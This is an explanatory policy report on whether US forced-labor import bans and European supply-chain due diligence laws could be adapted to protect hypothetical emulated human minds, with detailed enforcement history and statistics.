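# Forced-labor import bans and supply-chain laws as models for protecting emulated minds

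## What is the problem, and why look to forced-labor laws for an answer?

Forced labor is work that people do under threat of a penalty and have not offered to do voluntarily. Some countries try to fight it abroad by banning imports made with forced labor, or by requiring companies to look for abuse among their suppliers. A newer question is whether similar laws could protect emulated human minds. An emulation is a computer program that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to think and act as the brain's owner would. The question is hypothetical because nobody has emulated a human brain. If someone does, an employer could run the emulation in a country that allows treatment other countries forbid, and sell its work everywhere.

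### Emulation and its present state

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches the outputs of what it models by any means, while an emulation matches them by carrying out the same internal causal steps, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely invent one. An emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The distinction matters for protection because a program that imitates an engineer's complaints is weak evidence that anyone is suffering, much weaker than a program that runs the same processes as the engineer's brain.

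To build an emulation, researchers have to record a living brain's activity, map its wiring and turn both into a running model. Recording is the least advanced of these steps. Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. The best results that Zanichelli and colleagues found cover about 80 percent of the brain of a larval zebrafish and roughly half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, or one percent of the brain.

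Mapping has gone faster. In September 2026 an international consortium published the largest whole-brain wiring map to date, of a male fruit fly with 166,700 neurons. The map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labor, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The largest piece of human brain imaged in comparable detail is one cubic millimeter, and researchers had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping cost about $100 per neuron in recent zebrafish projects, down from $16,500 for the first worm. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost more than $8 trillion.

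Running models of the worm and the fly reproduce some behaviors, but how much they reproduce is disputed. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, its chief executive, Andregg (2026), reported "91% behavior accuracy" from a wiring map, a simple neuron model and a simulated body. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* replied that the simulated body already contained the routines for walking and grooming, and that the brain model merely switched them on. With such a body, the foundation pointed out, even a random number generator could appear to behave like a fly. The objection seems right at least in that fly-like behavior from such a setup is poor evidence about the brain model. The field has no agreed test for a faithful emulation, and a law that protected emulations would need one.

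Other projects with similar names have different aims. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. The team will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The model would be a simulation under the definition above, because this imaging does not resolve single neurons and a model fitted to a hundred people is not a copy of any one of them.

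Forecasts of when a human brain could be emulated differ by many decades. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists in autumn 2024 for *What are memories made of?* (2025). The median respondent expected an emulated worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. The median respondent also gave about a 40 percent chance that the structure of a well-preserved brain would be enough, even in theory, to build an emulation from. Fewer than one in ten of the scientists invited took part, so these figures are a rough guide at best. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a shorter estimate of "a few decades". *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) describes emulation as possible within the decade for animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees.

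AI could shorten all of these intervals. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to replace human researchers would compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. But they expect smaller gains where research depends on slow or expensive experiments, and brain emulation is short of the data that such experiments produce.

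### Why the work can move

An emulation would have a person's psychology, but it could be copied and sent like any other computer file. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a human brain's synapses, at one byte each, would take up about 100 terabytes, though a complete emulation might need much more. An ordinary data-center connection of ten gigabits per second can carry 100 terabytes in less than a day. An employer could keep the original and run a copy abroad, or run a thousand copies. It could also pause a copy, restart it from last month's saved state, or delete it.

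In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one, and that subjective time scales with the speed of the computer. An emulation running at a hundred times human speed would live through 100 days in a single day. They also warn that someone could create, imprison, mistreat or kill such minds with nothing visible outside the machine, and that pirating the software could amount to kidnapping.

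Suppose one country decides to protect emulations. It might require two hours of free running time for every hour of work. Each hour of work would then take three hours of computing, tripling the employer's bill for hardware and power. A ban on threats of deletion, a limit on copying or a duty to pay wages would add further costs. Employers of human workers also move to cheaper jurisdictions, but they have to build a factory there and train new people. An employer of emulations only needs to rent computers in a permissive country, one that allows what the first country forbids, and move the same workers there with all their skills.

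Several writers on digital minds (a term that covers conscious AI systems as well as emulations) have anticipated this problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that countries without legal protections for digital beings may outgrow those that have them, and that countries with protections may weaken them to keep up. The essay *Three kinds of digital minds governance* adds that local protections could encourage developers to hide signs that a system is a mind, as well as drive them abroad. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts in early 2025 where the first digital minds would be produced. Most expected production to concentrate in a few powerful countries, especially the United States and China, but some mentioned outsourced locations, the oceans and space.

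Bostrom and Shulman write that it would be undesirable for the most ethically concerned companies, countries or blocs to make themselves uncompetitive by adopting burdensome rules on their own, and that "multilateral action would be preferable". They offer this tentatively, and in 2023 they thought calls for government regulation were premature. Their objection applies only to rules heavy enough to push a country out of the market, so it leaves room for rules that cost little to follow. But the protections that matter most to an emulation, such as rest and freedom from threats, are probably expensive, and for those the objection is serious. If such protections drive a country's emulation industry abroad, the country loses the industry and the emulations are no better off.

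### The doubt about consciousness

All of this assumes there would be someone to protect. Bostrom and Shulman think a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious, because in their view consciousness depends on the computation and not on the material that carries it out.

The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch deny this. They rely on integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness belongs to physical systems whose parts form a single causal whole. They argue that a conventional computer would divide into many tiny, nearly independent parts, whatever program it ran. *Consciousness* (2014) argues that a simulation of a conscious brain, however detailed, "will not have consciousness", just as a simulated star does not bend space around the computer. A later statement of the theory, *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), allows that an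 artificial brain would be conscious in the sense that people are if its silicon parts had much the same causal structure as a natural brain. On this view, whether the same engineer deserved protection would depend on the kind of chip running the emulation.

Bostrom and Shulman reject integrated information theory. They argue that a good account of consciousness should help explain why people have the concept and talk about it, whereas under this theory a mind could do all the same things with or without consciousness. Their argument is strong for emulations, because the same processes that would make an engineer say she was in distress would make her emulation say so. It does not settle the matter, since Tononi and Koch accept that the behavior would be identical but deny that it shows anything about consciousness.

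Expert opinion leans toward Bostrom and Shulman, at least among people who study the question. In Caviola and Saad's survey, the median respondent gave a 90 percent chance that digital minds are possible in principle, and the group judged brain simulations the most likely kind to have experiences. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. Still, a legislature would not need certainty to act. Protecting emulations that feel nothing would waste money and some useful work, but failing to protect emulations that do feel could lead to the abuse of very large numbers of people, because an employer could copy them cheaply.

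### Governing what a country buys

A country usually cannot inspect foreign workplaces or punish foreign employers for what happens there, but it can decide what its own residents may buy. The forced-labor laws rest on this idea, which partly answers the worry about competitiveness. If a country bans an abusive practice at home and also refuses work produced by that practice abroad, foreign employers who use it can no longer undersell domestic ones in the home market. They can still do so in other markets, so much depends on how many countries join and how much they buy.

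Governments have two main tools for this. One is the import ban, which applies to the product. If forced workers sewed a shirt, customs officers may keep it out, even if the importer knew nothing about the workers. The United States has had such a law since 1930. A ban threatens the foreign producer's income directly, and the producer's own government does not have to agree to it. The difficulty is proving the connection between a particular shipment and the treatment of particular people, usually in a place that investigators cannot visit.

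A due diligence law requires a company to look for abuse in its supply chain and act on what it finds. A regulator or court then judges whether the company made a proper effort. France passed such a law in 2017. A company may be in breach for failing to look, even if its supply chain is free of abuse, and may comply despite missing some abuse if it searched honestly. Such a law can cover purchases that never pass through customs, which could matter a lot for work delivered electronically. But a company may satisfy it with questionnaires and audits without improving workers' lives.

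### A hypothetical engineering firm

Suppose a firm in a permissive country owns an emulation of a skilled engineer and runs 1,000 copies of her. It tells each copy that it will delete her if she misses her quota. The copies begin to differ as soon as they start work, and one that has run for a year has a year of memories that no other copy shares. This weakens an argument the firm might make, that deleting one copy destroys little because 999 others remain. Whether the threat makes this forced labor in the legal sense depends on what the law counts as a person and as consent.

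The firm sells to customers in a banning country, meaning one that refuses work produced under treatment it forbids. Some customers buy software, which arrives as files. Others pay for live technical help, in which a copy of the engineer answers questions and repairs systems, perhaps leaving nothing that an official could seize. The engineer's copies also design machines. A factory with ordinary paid employees builds and ships them, so customs officials inspect a physical product that free workers made from an unfree worker's design. The firm also sells copies of the engineer herself, for customers to run on their own computers. The import is then the mistreated worker, and a country that refuses her entry leaves her with the firm.

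## How does the United States ban goods made with forced labor, and how firmly does it enforce the ban?

The United States bans imports made with forced labor mainly through two statutes, and few other countries enforce anything like this ban. Under Section 307 of the Tariff Act of 1930, customs officials can stop a product once they have evidence that its producer used forced labor. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021, they presume that all goods from Xinjiang or from a list of companies were made with forced labor, unless the importer proves otherwise. The second approach looks more promising for protecting emulations, because customs officials would rarely get evidence of what happened inside a foreign data center.

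### From complaint to seizure

Section 307 applies to anything that forced laborers, including forced or indentured children, mined, produced or manufactured "wholly or in part". The words "in part" mean that the ban covers forced labor even at early stages of the supply chain. If forced laborers picked the cotton for a shirt, importing the shirt is illegal even if well-paid workers in another country sewed it.

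U.S. Customs and Border Protection (Customs) enforces the ban. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 307 and Imports Produced by Forced Labor* (2026), the procedure begins with a complaint. Anyone with "reason to believe" that forced labor went into a class of imports, including a union, a rival manufacturer or an escaped worker, may tell the agency's commissioner. The commissioner then investigates as far as the amount and reliability of the information seem to warrant. Enforcement therefore depends a good deal on the agency's judgment and budget. In 2020 Customs told congressional auditors that it had dropped some investigations for lack of staff.

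If the evidence "reasonably but not conclusively indicates" forced labor, the commissioner issues a withhold release order, which tells officers at every port to detain the goods it names. The standard is low. *New Compliance Tools* (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, 2026) summarizes guidance that Customs gave importers in June 2026, which describes the test as "reasonable suspicion", roughly what an American police officer needs to stop someone in the street. Customs looks for warning signs cataloged by the International Labour Organization. When it blocked garments from the Mauritian manufacturer Firemount in November 2025, it cited debt bondage, deception and abuse of the workers' vulnerability, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2026).

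Most withhold release orders name a single company. On June 23, 2026, Customs issued two orders against garment factories in Jordan, Needle Craft and Casual Wear Apparel, and began detaining their clothes the same day, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Withhold Release Orders (WROs) on Garments Produced in Jordan* (2026). An importer has three months to contest the detention or send the clothes to another country. It can argue that the order does not cover the clothes, perhaps because another factory made them, or that no forced labor went into them. An importer who contests the detention must show that it made "every reasonable effort" to find out who made the goods and their components and under what kind of labor. If the importer neither contests the detention nor exports the clothes, Customs may treat them as abandoned and destroy them.

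The right to re-export weakens the ban. The factory loses an American sale, but its customer can offer the shirts in a country without a ban. Re-export would matter even less for an emulation's work, because returning a file costs nothing and the seller still has the original.

When the evidence becomes stronger, Customs may publish a Finding. It can then seize shipments and begin forfeiture, the legal process by which the government takes ownership of them. The Congressional Research Service describes a Finding as a conclusive determination, but the 2026 guidance requires only probable cause, the standard for an arrest, which is well short of proof at trial. An importer generally has 30 days to petition against a seizure. Customs published a Finding against Sime Darby Plantation, a Malaysian palm oil producer, in January 2022 and later let the company's oil in again, as Sandler, Travis &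 Rosenberg's *Import Restrictions on Goods Made with Palm Oil Lifted* reports.

Findings are much rarer than orders, probably because an order already imposes most of the cost. Importers pay storage fees while their goods are detained, and winter coats released in April are hard to sell.

The public mostly cannot tell how many shipments the orders stop, because Customs publishes the product, manufacturer and status of each order but generally not detentions, re-exports or seizures under Section 307. Customs also keeps its standards of evidence vague. Advocacy groups say they cannot tell what proof a complaint needs, and some in industry raise a similar objection. This is a weakness in a system that relies on outsiders to start cases, since someone may take a personal risk to smuggle documents out of a factory without knowing what would be enough.

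### The exception that emptied the law

For more than 70 years, Customs rarely used this power. Congress had passed Section 307 largely to protect American workers from competition with forced labor abroad, and humanitarian concerns were secondary. Congress also wanted Americans to keep getting products such as coffee, tea and rubber, which forced laborers often produced, so it allowed imports of goods made with forced labor when domestic production could not meet the "consumptive demand" of the United States.

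As manufacturing moved abroad, importers could claim the exception for more and more products, without any change to the law, because American producers made too little of them or none at all. Customs stopped no products under Section 307 between 2000 and 2015. Congress repealed the exception in an act of 2015, and Customs has since blocked more products than in the previous 85 years. In 2018 it also began issuing orders against whole categories of goods and whole regions, where earlier orders had usually named one product from one producer.

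A country that banned the products of mistreated emulations would probably come under pressure to make the same exception. The engineering firm's thousand copies might do work that no domestic workforce could match. Domestic production would then never meet demand, and an exception like the one from 1930 would let in nearly everything the ban was meant to keep out. The American experience suggests that such a law could stay on the books for decades and block almost no imports.

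Even without the exception, Customs enforces a modest number of orders. In January 2026 it was enforcing 55 orders and 8 Findings. Clark Hill's *Customs and Border Protection Issues Withhold Release Orders* reports 58 orders and 8 Findings after the Jordanian cases in June. On September 29 Customs added two more orders, against the Indonesian palm oil producers Mitra Aneka Rezeki and Hardaya Inti Plantation, which brings the total to 60 orders if it has lifted none since June. New orders have become slightly more frequent, rising from two in 2024 and five in 2025 to at least six in the first nine months of 2026.

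The Department of Labor's 2024 list gives a sense of how much the orders leave out. It includes at least 75 goods made with forced labor, in 44 countries and territories, and another 35 products made using such goods. Most entries describe an industry with many producers, and an order against two palm oil companies does not cover other palm oil producers.

### A presumption against a whole region

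Case-by-case enforcement works worst where a government organizes the forced labor itself, because inspectors cannot work honestly there and workers cannot safely speak to them. Congress concluded that this was happening in Xinjiang, a region in western China where the government has detained Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim groups and put them to work. The think tank CSIS, in *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, says the ban covers goods from the whole region because state-imposed forced labor is resistant to audits, inspection and remediation. Congress passed the Uyghur Act almost unanimously in December 2021, and it took effect in June 2022.

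Under the act, Customs presumes that any product made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on an official entity list, was made with forced labor and that Section 307 therefore bars it. This presumption is rebuttable, meaning that it holds until someone proves it false. The government only has to connect the goods to the region or to a listed company, and no longer needs evidence about the particular factory.

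An importer can contest a detention in two ways. Suppose Customs detains solar panels from Vietnam because it suspects that their polysilicon, the purified silicon in the cells, came from Xinjiang. The importer may ask for an applicability review and present records showing that the polysilicon came from Germany. If Customs accepts the records, the act does not apply, and the importer does not have to prove anything about working conditions in Xinjiang. Or the importer may ask for an exception review, in which it accepts that the polysilicon came from Xinjiang and must prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that no forced labor was used to make it. In American courts, that standard is higher than the more-likely-than-not test used in ordinary civil cases and lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction.

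McAllister and colleagues explain that under the 2026 guidance, Customs may detain or exclude goods it only suspects of a connection to Xinjiang or a listed company. A detention notice gives the importer 30 days to respond by either route. If Customs has already determined that the goods came from Xinjiang or a listed company, it excludes them at once. The importer may then export or destroy them, or lodge a protest with evidence within 180 days.

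For both routes, Customs expects purchase orders, production records, transport records and similar documents for each stage back to the raw material. Affidavits, redacted records and untranslated documents are unlikely to satisfy it, and in an exception review a gap in one supplier's records can make the whole case fail. For some goods, Customs can check the documents by testing where the material came from. It has opened laboratories in Savannah, Los Angeles and New York that measure isotopes, variants of chemical elements whose proportions differ from place to place.

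It would be very hard to prove that workers in Xinjiang were treated well, because no independent auditor can work there, so importers can realistically hope only to prove that their goods came from somewhere else. The public figures don't show how often anyone has proved good treatment, because they combine releases on both grounds, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) points out. In practice, the act mainly restricts where goods come from. It puts pressure on Xinjiang as a whole, but any decent employer there has almost no way to earn an exemption. A presumption against all emulated work from a permissive country would have the same defect unless a good employer could open its machines to inspection in a way that foreigners trusted.

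Congress had used such a presumption once before. Since 2017 the United States has presumed that anything North Korean citizens produce, anywhere in the world, is made with forced labor. The importer again needs clear and convincing evidence to the contrary. Because this presumption follows the workers, it would cover a North Korean crew in a Chinese fish-processing plant as well as a factory in Pyongyang. It may therefore be the better precedent for emulations, whom an employer could move between countries in a day. A legislature could apply a presumption to all copies of a particular emulation, wherever they ran, if officials could tell which emulation they were copied from.

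### The entity list

The list extends the presumption to companies outside Xinjiang. A seven-agency task force, chaired by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), decides which companies to list. A company qualifies if, for example, it sources material from Xinjiang or works with the regional government to move Uyghurs and others to jobs outside the region. The presumption then covers everything the company makes, in any factory.

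The list began with 20 entities in June 2022 and had reached 65 by May 2024, when the task force added 26 at once, most of them cotton traders, according to JD Supra's *In a Single Action DHS Adds 26 Entities*. The government added 37 in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, and the law firm ArentFox Schiff (2026) links more than 20 of those to textiles. The list had 144 entries by January 2025 and did not change again until July 31, 2026. DHS then announced 43 additions, the largest single expansion so far, bringing the total to 187, according to Thompson Hine's *DHS Updates UFLPA Entity List with 43 Additional Chinese Companies* (2026).

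Three more companies joined the list on October 29, for a total of 190. They are BGI Group, BGI Genomics and MGI Tech, affiliated Chinese makers of gene-sequencing technology. According to Newsroom America's *DHS Bars Three Chinese Genomics Companies from U.S. Market Over Forced Labor* (2026), DHS accused them of helping Xinjiang's government build a mass surveillance system, using genetic data to monitor ethnic minorities. It placed all three under the heading for companies that help move forced laborers or persecuted people out of Xinjiang, and two of them also under the heading for sourcing from the region or from government labor schemes. But the evidence in the announcement concerns genetic testing and surveillance far more than working conditions. The government may have other evidence that it has not published. If not, it has begun to use a forced-labor list to punish a different abuse,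 which may be a good cause but makes the list less informative about labor.

At least one company has challenged its listing in the Court of International Trade, the federal court for customs disputes. CSIS reports that the court "appeared to uphold the government's process" and treats this as strong evidence that the task force's procedures are sound. The ruling matters because the act would have lost much of its force if the list had failed in court. But the ruling concerns how the government lists companies, and a court could still object to how Customs handles a particular shipment.

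### Counting the shipments

Since March 2023, Customs has published a web page of enforcement figures for the Uyghur Act, going back to June 21, 2022. The page leaves out withhold release orders and the North Korean cases, as the law firm Thompson Hine (2023) noted when the page opened. In 2026 Customs redefined a "shipment" as an individual import transaction (U.S. Customs and Border Protection, *Revamped Forced Labor Website and 2026 Update*), so one delivery that used to count once can presumably now count several times.

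The change, not a sudden jump in enforcement, explains why sources report such different shipment counts. Troutman Pepper Locke put the total at more than 18,000 shipments, worth about $3.81 billion, in early 2026. The Congressional Research Service put it at about 42,000 shipments, worth $3.9 billion, as of March. The values barely differ, so they are the safer guide to change over time. Shipment counts are comparable only within one series.

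The table gives the old count. Its early figures come from two bulletins by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *UFLPA Enforcement Data Provided by CBP* and the later *CBP Updates Forced Labor Enforcement Statistics*. The figure for fiscal 2024 (the government's fiscal year begins in October) is calculated from a monthly average of 383 that Customs gave to The Capitol Forum, the news service that published *Trump's U.S. Customs and Border Protection Has Dramatically Reduced Policing* (2025). The fiscal 2025 figure comes from Troutman Pepper Locke, and the totals to August 2025 come from Shcheglazova (2025), a trade adviser at Thompson Hine.

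| Period | Shipments stopped (old count) | Value | Denied entry when reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 21, 2022 to March 3, 2023 | 3,237 | over $950 million | 424 |
| October to December 2023 | 1,146 | $483 million | 196 |
| Fiscal year 2024 | about 4,600 | – | – |
| Fiscal year 2025 | about 7,325 | – | – |
| June 2022 to August 1, 2025 | over 16,700 | about $3.7 billion | over 10,000 |

Customs was slow to decide at first. By March 2023 it had released about a third of the shipments it had stopped, denied 13 percent, and was still deciding on more than half. It released about 6.5 percent of the shipments it stopped in fiscal 2025, so it has since become either much stricter or better at choosing what to stop.

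By August 2025 Customs had refused entry to about 60 percent of the shipments it had stopped. The refused shipments were worth nearly $900 million, less than a quarter of the value of all stopped shipments. They averaged about $90,000 each, while the others averaged more than $400,000. This may be because large importers can better afford the records that get shipments released, or because many of the expensive shipments arrived in the early months, when Customs was letting more through.

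The value of shipments has fallen steeply, even though fiscal 2025 was the record year by number of shipments. JD Supra's *UFLPA Enforcement*, which relies on Customs data in *The Wall Street Journal*, gives $1.58 billion for 2023, $1.40 billion for 2024 and about $183 million for 2025. These are calendar years, so they do not line up exactly with the fiscal years in the table.

Part of the explanation is that Customs turned to cheaper goods. In 2023 it stopped roughly 365 shipments a month, worth about $360,000 each. Judging by the months with available counts, the average value in 2025 cannot have been much above $50,000. Miller & Chevalier's *UFLPA Enforcement* describes the shift as beginning in 2024. Electronics still led that year, with 2,173 detentions by the end of November, but detentions of automotive and aerospace goods had grown by nearly 1,600 percent in a year. Checking more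 industries is probably an improvement, since forced labor in Xinjiang reaches well beyond solar panels. But the shift began before 2025, and it cannot explain the change in the number of shipments stopped that spring.

### The fall in 2025

Customs stopped 1,319 shipments in December 2024, 1,945 in January 2025 and 991 in February, together more than half of the total for fiscal 2025. It stopped 549 in June but fewer than 200 a month in April, May and July, a level not seen since the act's first month in force.

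In early September, the Customs website showed only 14 shipments for July, a number that CSIS repeated and called "unprecedentedly low". After The Capitol Forum asked about it, Customs revised the figure to 184 and did not answer a question about why. The original figure was wrong, or at least incomplete, but 184 is still only about half the monthly average from January 2023 to September 2024.

Customs denied that it had relaxed enforcement. A spokesperson said that the numbers vary with trade patterns and that the agency had averaged 565 detentions a month so far in fiscal 2025, up from 383 the year before. The average is accurate, but it was raised by the winter peak, when importers were rushing goods into the country ahead of new tariffs. Some decline was bound to follow that rush.

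Less trade with China does not explain the rest of the drop in stops very well. Imports from China fell after President Trump announced tariffs on April 2, 2025, but The Capitol Forum found that combined imports from China, Malaysia, Vietnam, Thailand, India and Mexico held steady, and Customs routinely finds Xinjiang materials in goods from those other five countries. Better compliance by importers could also have reduced stops, but that would normally happen over many months, and the count fell from 991 in February to under 200 in April.

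The most likely explanation is that Customs was busy with other work. Shawn Bhimani, who studies forced labor in supply chains at Northeastern University, told The Capitol Forum that the agency had prioritized tariffs over enforcing the Uyghur Act. In May the government also ended an exemption that had let packages from China worth less than $800 enter with little paperwork. This gave officers far more to process, though it also brought more parcels under scrutiny, which should have led to more stops. The evidence is circumstantial, and no internal record of how Customs assigned its staff has become public.

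Other cuts came too late to have caused the drop, but they may weaken later cases. In July 2025 the State Department dismissed about 80 percent of the staff of its human rights bureau. The administration also cut grants to outside groups whose research had helped officials decide which goods to stop. Enforcing an import ban requires information about conditions in distant factories, and that information comes mostly from people outside Customs.

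Congress helped build the system by giving Customs about $99 million for the act in fiscal 2022, more than three times what it had first set aside. It gave the task force no money for the entity list, so the seven agencies staffed that work from their existing budgets. This showed that a government can run such a list cheaply, but it also left the list without dedicated funding to protect it when priorities changed.

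Importers noticed the decline. Laura Murphy, who worked on enforcement of the act at DHS and is now at CSIS, said that companies were moving staff from work on forced labor to work on tariffs. Compliance specialists in industries that Customs had not yet targeted told her that executives were listening to them less than before. Such interviews cannot show how widespread the change was, but it is what one would expect. Customs can examine only a small share of imports, so the ban relies largely on importers' fear of detention, which weakens when detentions fall.

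### Where enforcement stands in late 2026

The government began to put more emphasis on enforcement in mid-2026. On June 3 President Trump signed an executive order telling the secretary of homeland security and the attorney general to prioritize forced labor in customs enforcement. That month Customs published its new guidance and issued three withhold release orders, against the Jordanian factories and a Serbian copper producer. Morgan Lewis' *Recent Trade Actions by US Government Signal Renewed Focus on Forced Labor* (2026) treats these steps as signs that enforcement is reviving. In July the government imposed tariffs after investigating 60 economies that, in its view, had failed to keep goods made with forced labor out of their own markets.

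Officials also began to threaten prosecution. When DHS announced the 43 additions to the entity list, an assistant secretary warned that importers who knowingly evaded the ban would face criminal charges. Covington's *DHS Expands UFLPA Entity List Amid Intensifying Enforcement Landscape* (2026) describes this as a simultaneous escalation of civil, administrative and criminal enforcement. The task force that would bring such cases, which DHS runs with the Department of Justice, reports more than $1 billion in penalties, recoveries and charged losses in its first year. That sum covers trade fraud in general, so it is weak evidence of how firmly the forced-labor ban is enforced. If prosecutions happened, they would change importers' calculations considerably, because managers would risk prison and not just the loss of a shipment, which a company can treat as a business expense.

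The detention figures show much less of a revival. *CBP Updates UFLPA Statistics Dashboard* (Miller, 2026) reports that Customs stopped goods worth $69.16 million between October and December 2025. That is about a seventh of the value for the same months of 2023. McAllister and colleagues, whose numbers appear to follow the new count, report 17,651 detentions and 10,959 denials from October 2024 through April 2026. The goods in detention were worth a total of only $295 million, including $180 million of electronics. McAllister and colleagues judge that enforcement in fiscal 2026 was about level with fiscal 2025.

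Members of Congress from both parties are not satisfied with enforcement. In a letter of September 3, 2026, eight of them welcomed the 43 new listings but cited reports of "substantially declining detention activity in key high-risk sectors" (Office of Rep. Chris Smith, 2026). They asked DHS how many people it had working on the act compared with 2024. Their understanding was that hundreds more companies were awaiting a decision on whether they would be listed.

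ABC News' *US agency under scrutiny after watchdog warns of forced labor* (2026) reported criticism of Customs outside the Xinjiang cases, after a watchdog group warned in August that forced labor persists in the sugarcane fields of the Dominican Republic. Such cases come under Section 307. Customs publishes no running count of detentions under that section, so outsiders cannot check whether its enforcement has become stricter.

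## What do the European laws require, and have they been enforced?

European governments have mostly relied on due diligence laws. France has had one since 2017, and Germany's took effect in 2023. Enforcement has been mild. French courts took more than six years to first rule on the substance of a case. The German regulator has pursued dozens of complaints, but it had issued no order or fine in any of those counted by autumn 2025. The European Union passed a similar law in 2024, then cut it back heavily in 2026, before any company had to comply. The EU has also adopted a product ban closer to the American one, which will apply from December 14, 2027.

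### What a company has to do

The French and German laws require roughly the same steps. Suppose a clothing retailer buys shirts from a factory in Malaysia that employs migrants from Bangladesh. The retailer must first map its risks by identifying where in its business and supply chain abuse is most likely and would be worst. Migrant workers often borrow heavily to pay recruitment agents, so the retailer should rank debt bondage at the factory as a high risk.

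The retailer then has to try to prevent workers from being charged recruitment fees. It might ban the fees in its contract, pay enough for the factory to cover recruitment costs itself, and check that workers are no longer paying. If it learns that they did pay, it has to work toward a remedy, probably by pressing the factory to repay them. It also needs a complaints channel, which here would have to work in Bengali and protect workers from retaliation. Finally, it has to keep a record of all this and report on it. The shirts stay on sale even if the retailer does none of these things, because the laws do not apply to the product itself.

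### France leaves enforcement to the courts

The French law applies to companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, counting their subsidiaries. Each must publish a "vigilance plan" covering its own operations, the companies it controls, and the suppliers and subcontractors with which it has an established commercial relationship. The wording leaves unclear how far the duty extends beyond direct suppliers. The duty would cover the Malaysian factory if the retailer ordered from it regularly, but perhaps not the farm that grew the cotton.

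No French government agency supervises the plans. A union, a campaign group or anyone else with a legitimate interest can send the company a formal notice. If the company has not complied after three months, they can ask a court to order compliance and impose a penalty for each day of delay. Victims can also sue for damages, but they have to show that a proper plan would have prevented the harm. Parliament also wanted fines of up to €30 million in the worst cases, but the Constitutional Council struck them out before the law took effect because the duties were too vague to justify punishment.

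Courts decided most of the early cases on procedural grounds. In February 2023 the Paris court rejected a claim against TotalEnergies over an oil project in Uganda and Tanzania because the campaigners' demands in court differed too much from the formal notice they had sent in 2019. The first ruling on whether a company's plan was good enough came on December 5, 2023, against La Poste, the state-owned postal company. According to Baker McKenzie's *First conviction of a company*, the union SUD PTT brought the case over the working conditions of undocumented workers in some of its subsidiaries.

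The court ordered La Poste to draw up a more precise risk map, base its checks on subcontractors on that map, consult the unions on a system for raising alarms, and monitor whether its measures worked. Gide's *First judgment on the merits based on the French "duty of vigilance"* reports that the Paris Court of Appeal upheld all of these orders on June 17, 2025. Linklaters' *French Duty of Vigilance Law* describes the appeal ruling as a shift toward stricter demands for precision and for ranking risks by severity. A company now takes a legal risk if it only lists everything that might go wrong in its business.

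But the first court refused to fine La Poste because the company had already begun to improve its plan, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks such lawsuits. The court also refused to make La Poste publish the names of its suppliers and subcontractors, which it regarded as trade secrets. The union won a better plan, which may protect workers in future, but the undocumented workers whose treatment had prompted the case got nothing from the judgment. When the appeal ended, more than eight years after the law passed, La Poste was still the only company convicted under it.

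The next important judgment came on March 12, 2026, in a case against the cosmetics group Yves Rocher. Workers at its Turkish subsidiary had lost their jobs after joining a union, and dozens of them sought compensation in Paris. Bright, da Graça Pires and Jouen call the judgment a landmark that builds on the La Poste rulings. The case matters because it tested the part of the law on compensating identifiable people for past harm, which the La Poste case had not.

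### Germany has a regulator

Germany gave enforcement to a public agency, the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA). The German act applies to companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany, down from 3,000 in its first year. In October 2025 it applied to about 5,200 companies, according to the federal government's answer to parliament (Bundesregierung, 2025).

These companies must analyze risks in their own operations and at their direct suppliers every year. For suppliers further up the chain, they need to act only once they have "substantiated knowledge" of a possible violation, such as a credible press report. The retailer would have to examine the Malaysian factory regularly but could ignore the cotton farm until someone brought it evidence. This keeps the work manageable but gives companies a reason not to look closely at where their raw materials come from.

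BAFA can demand documents, inspect premises in Germany, order a company to fix a problem and impose fines. For companies with more than €400 million in annual turnover, fines can reach 2 percent of that turnover. The act creates no right to damages, so workers must sue for compensation under other laws. But anyone who can plausibly claim that a company's failure violated their rights can require BAFA to investigate.

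By autumn 2025 BAFA had received 557 complaints. The German government told parliament that 76 percent of them were unrelated to the act's duties or concerned companies it did not cover. BAFA had decided to investigate 74 and had closed 46 of those by the end of August. It had issued no orders, fines or formal warnings in any of these cases. Some companies may have solved the problem voluntarily once BAFA contacted them, since the agency describes its approach as cooperative. *Zwei Jahre Lieferkettengesetz*, a study by the German church charity Brot für die Welt, found hardly any effective remedy for the people who complained.

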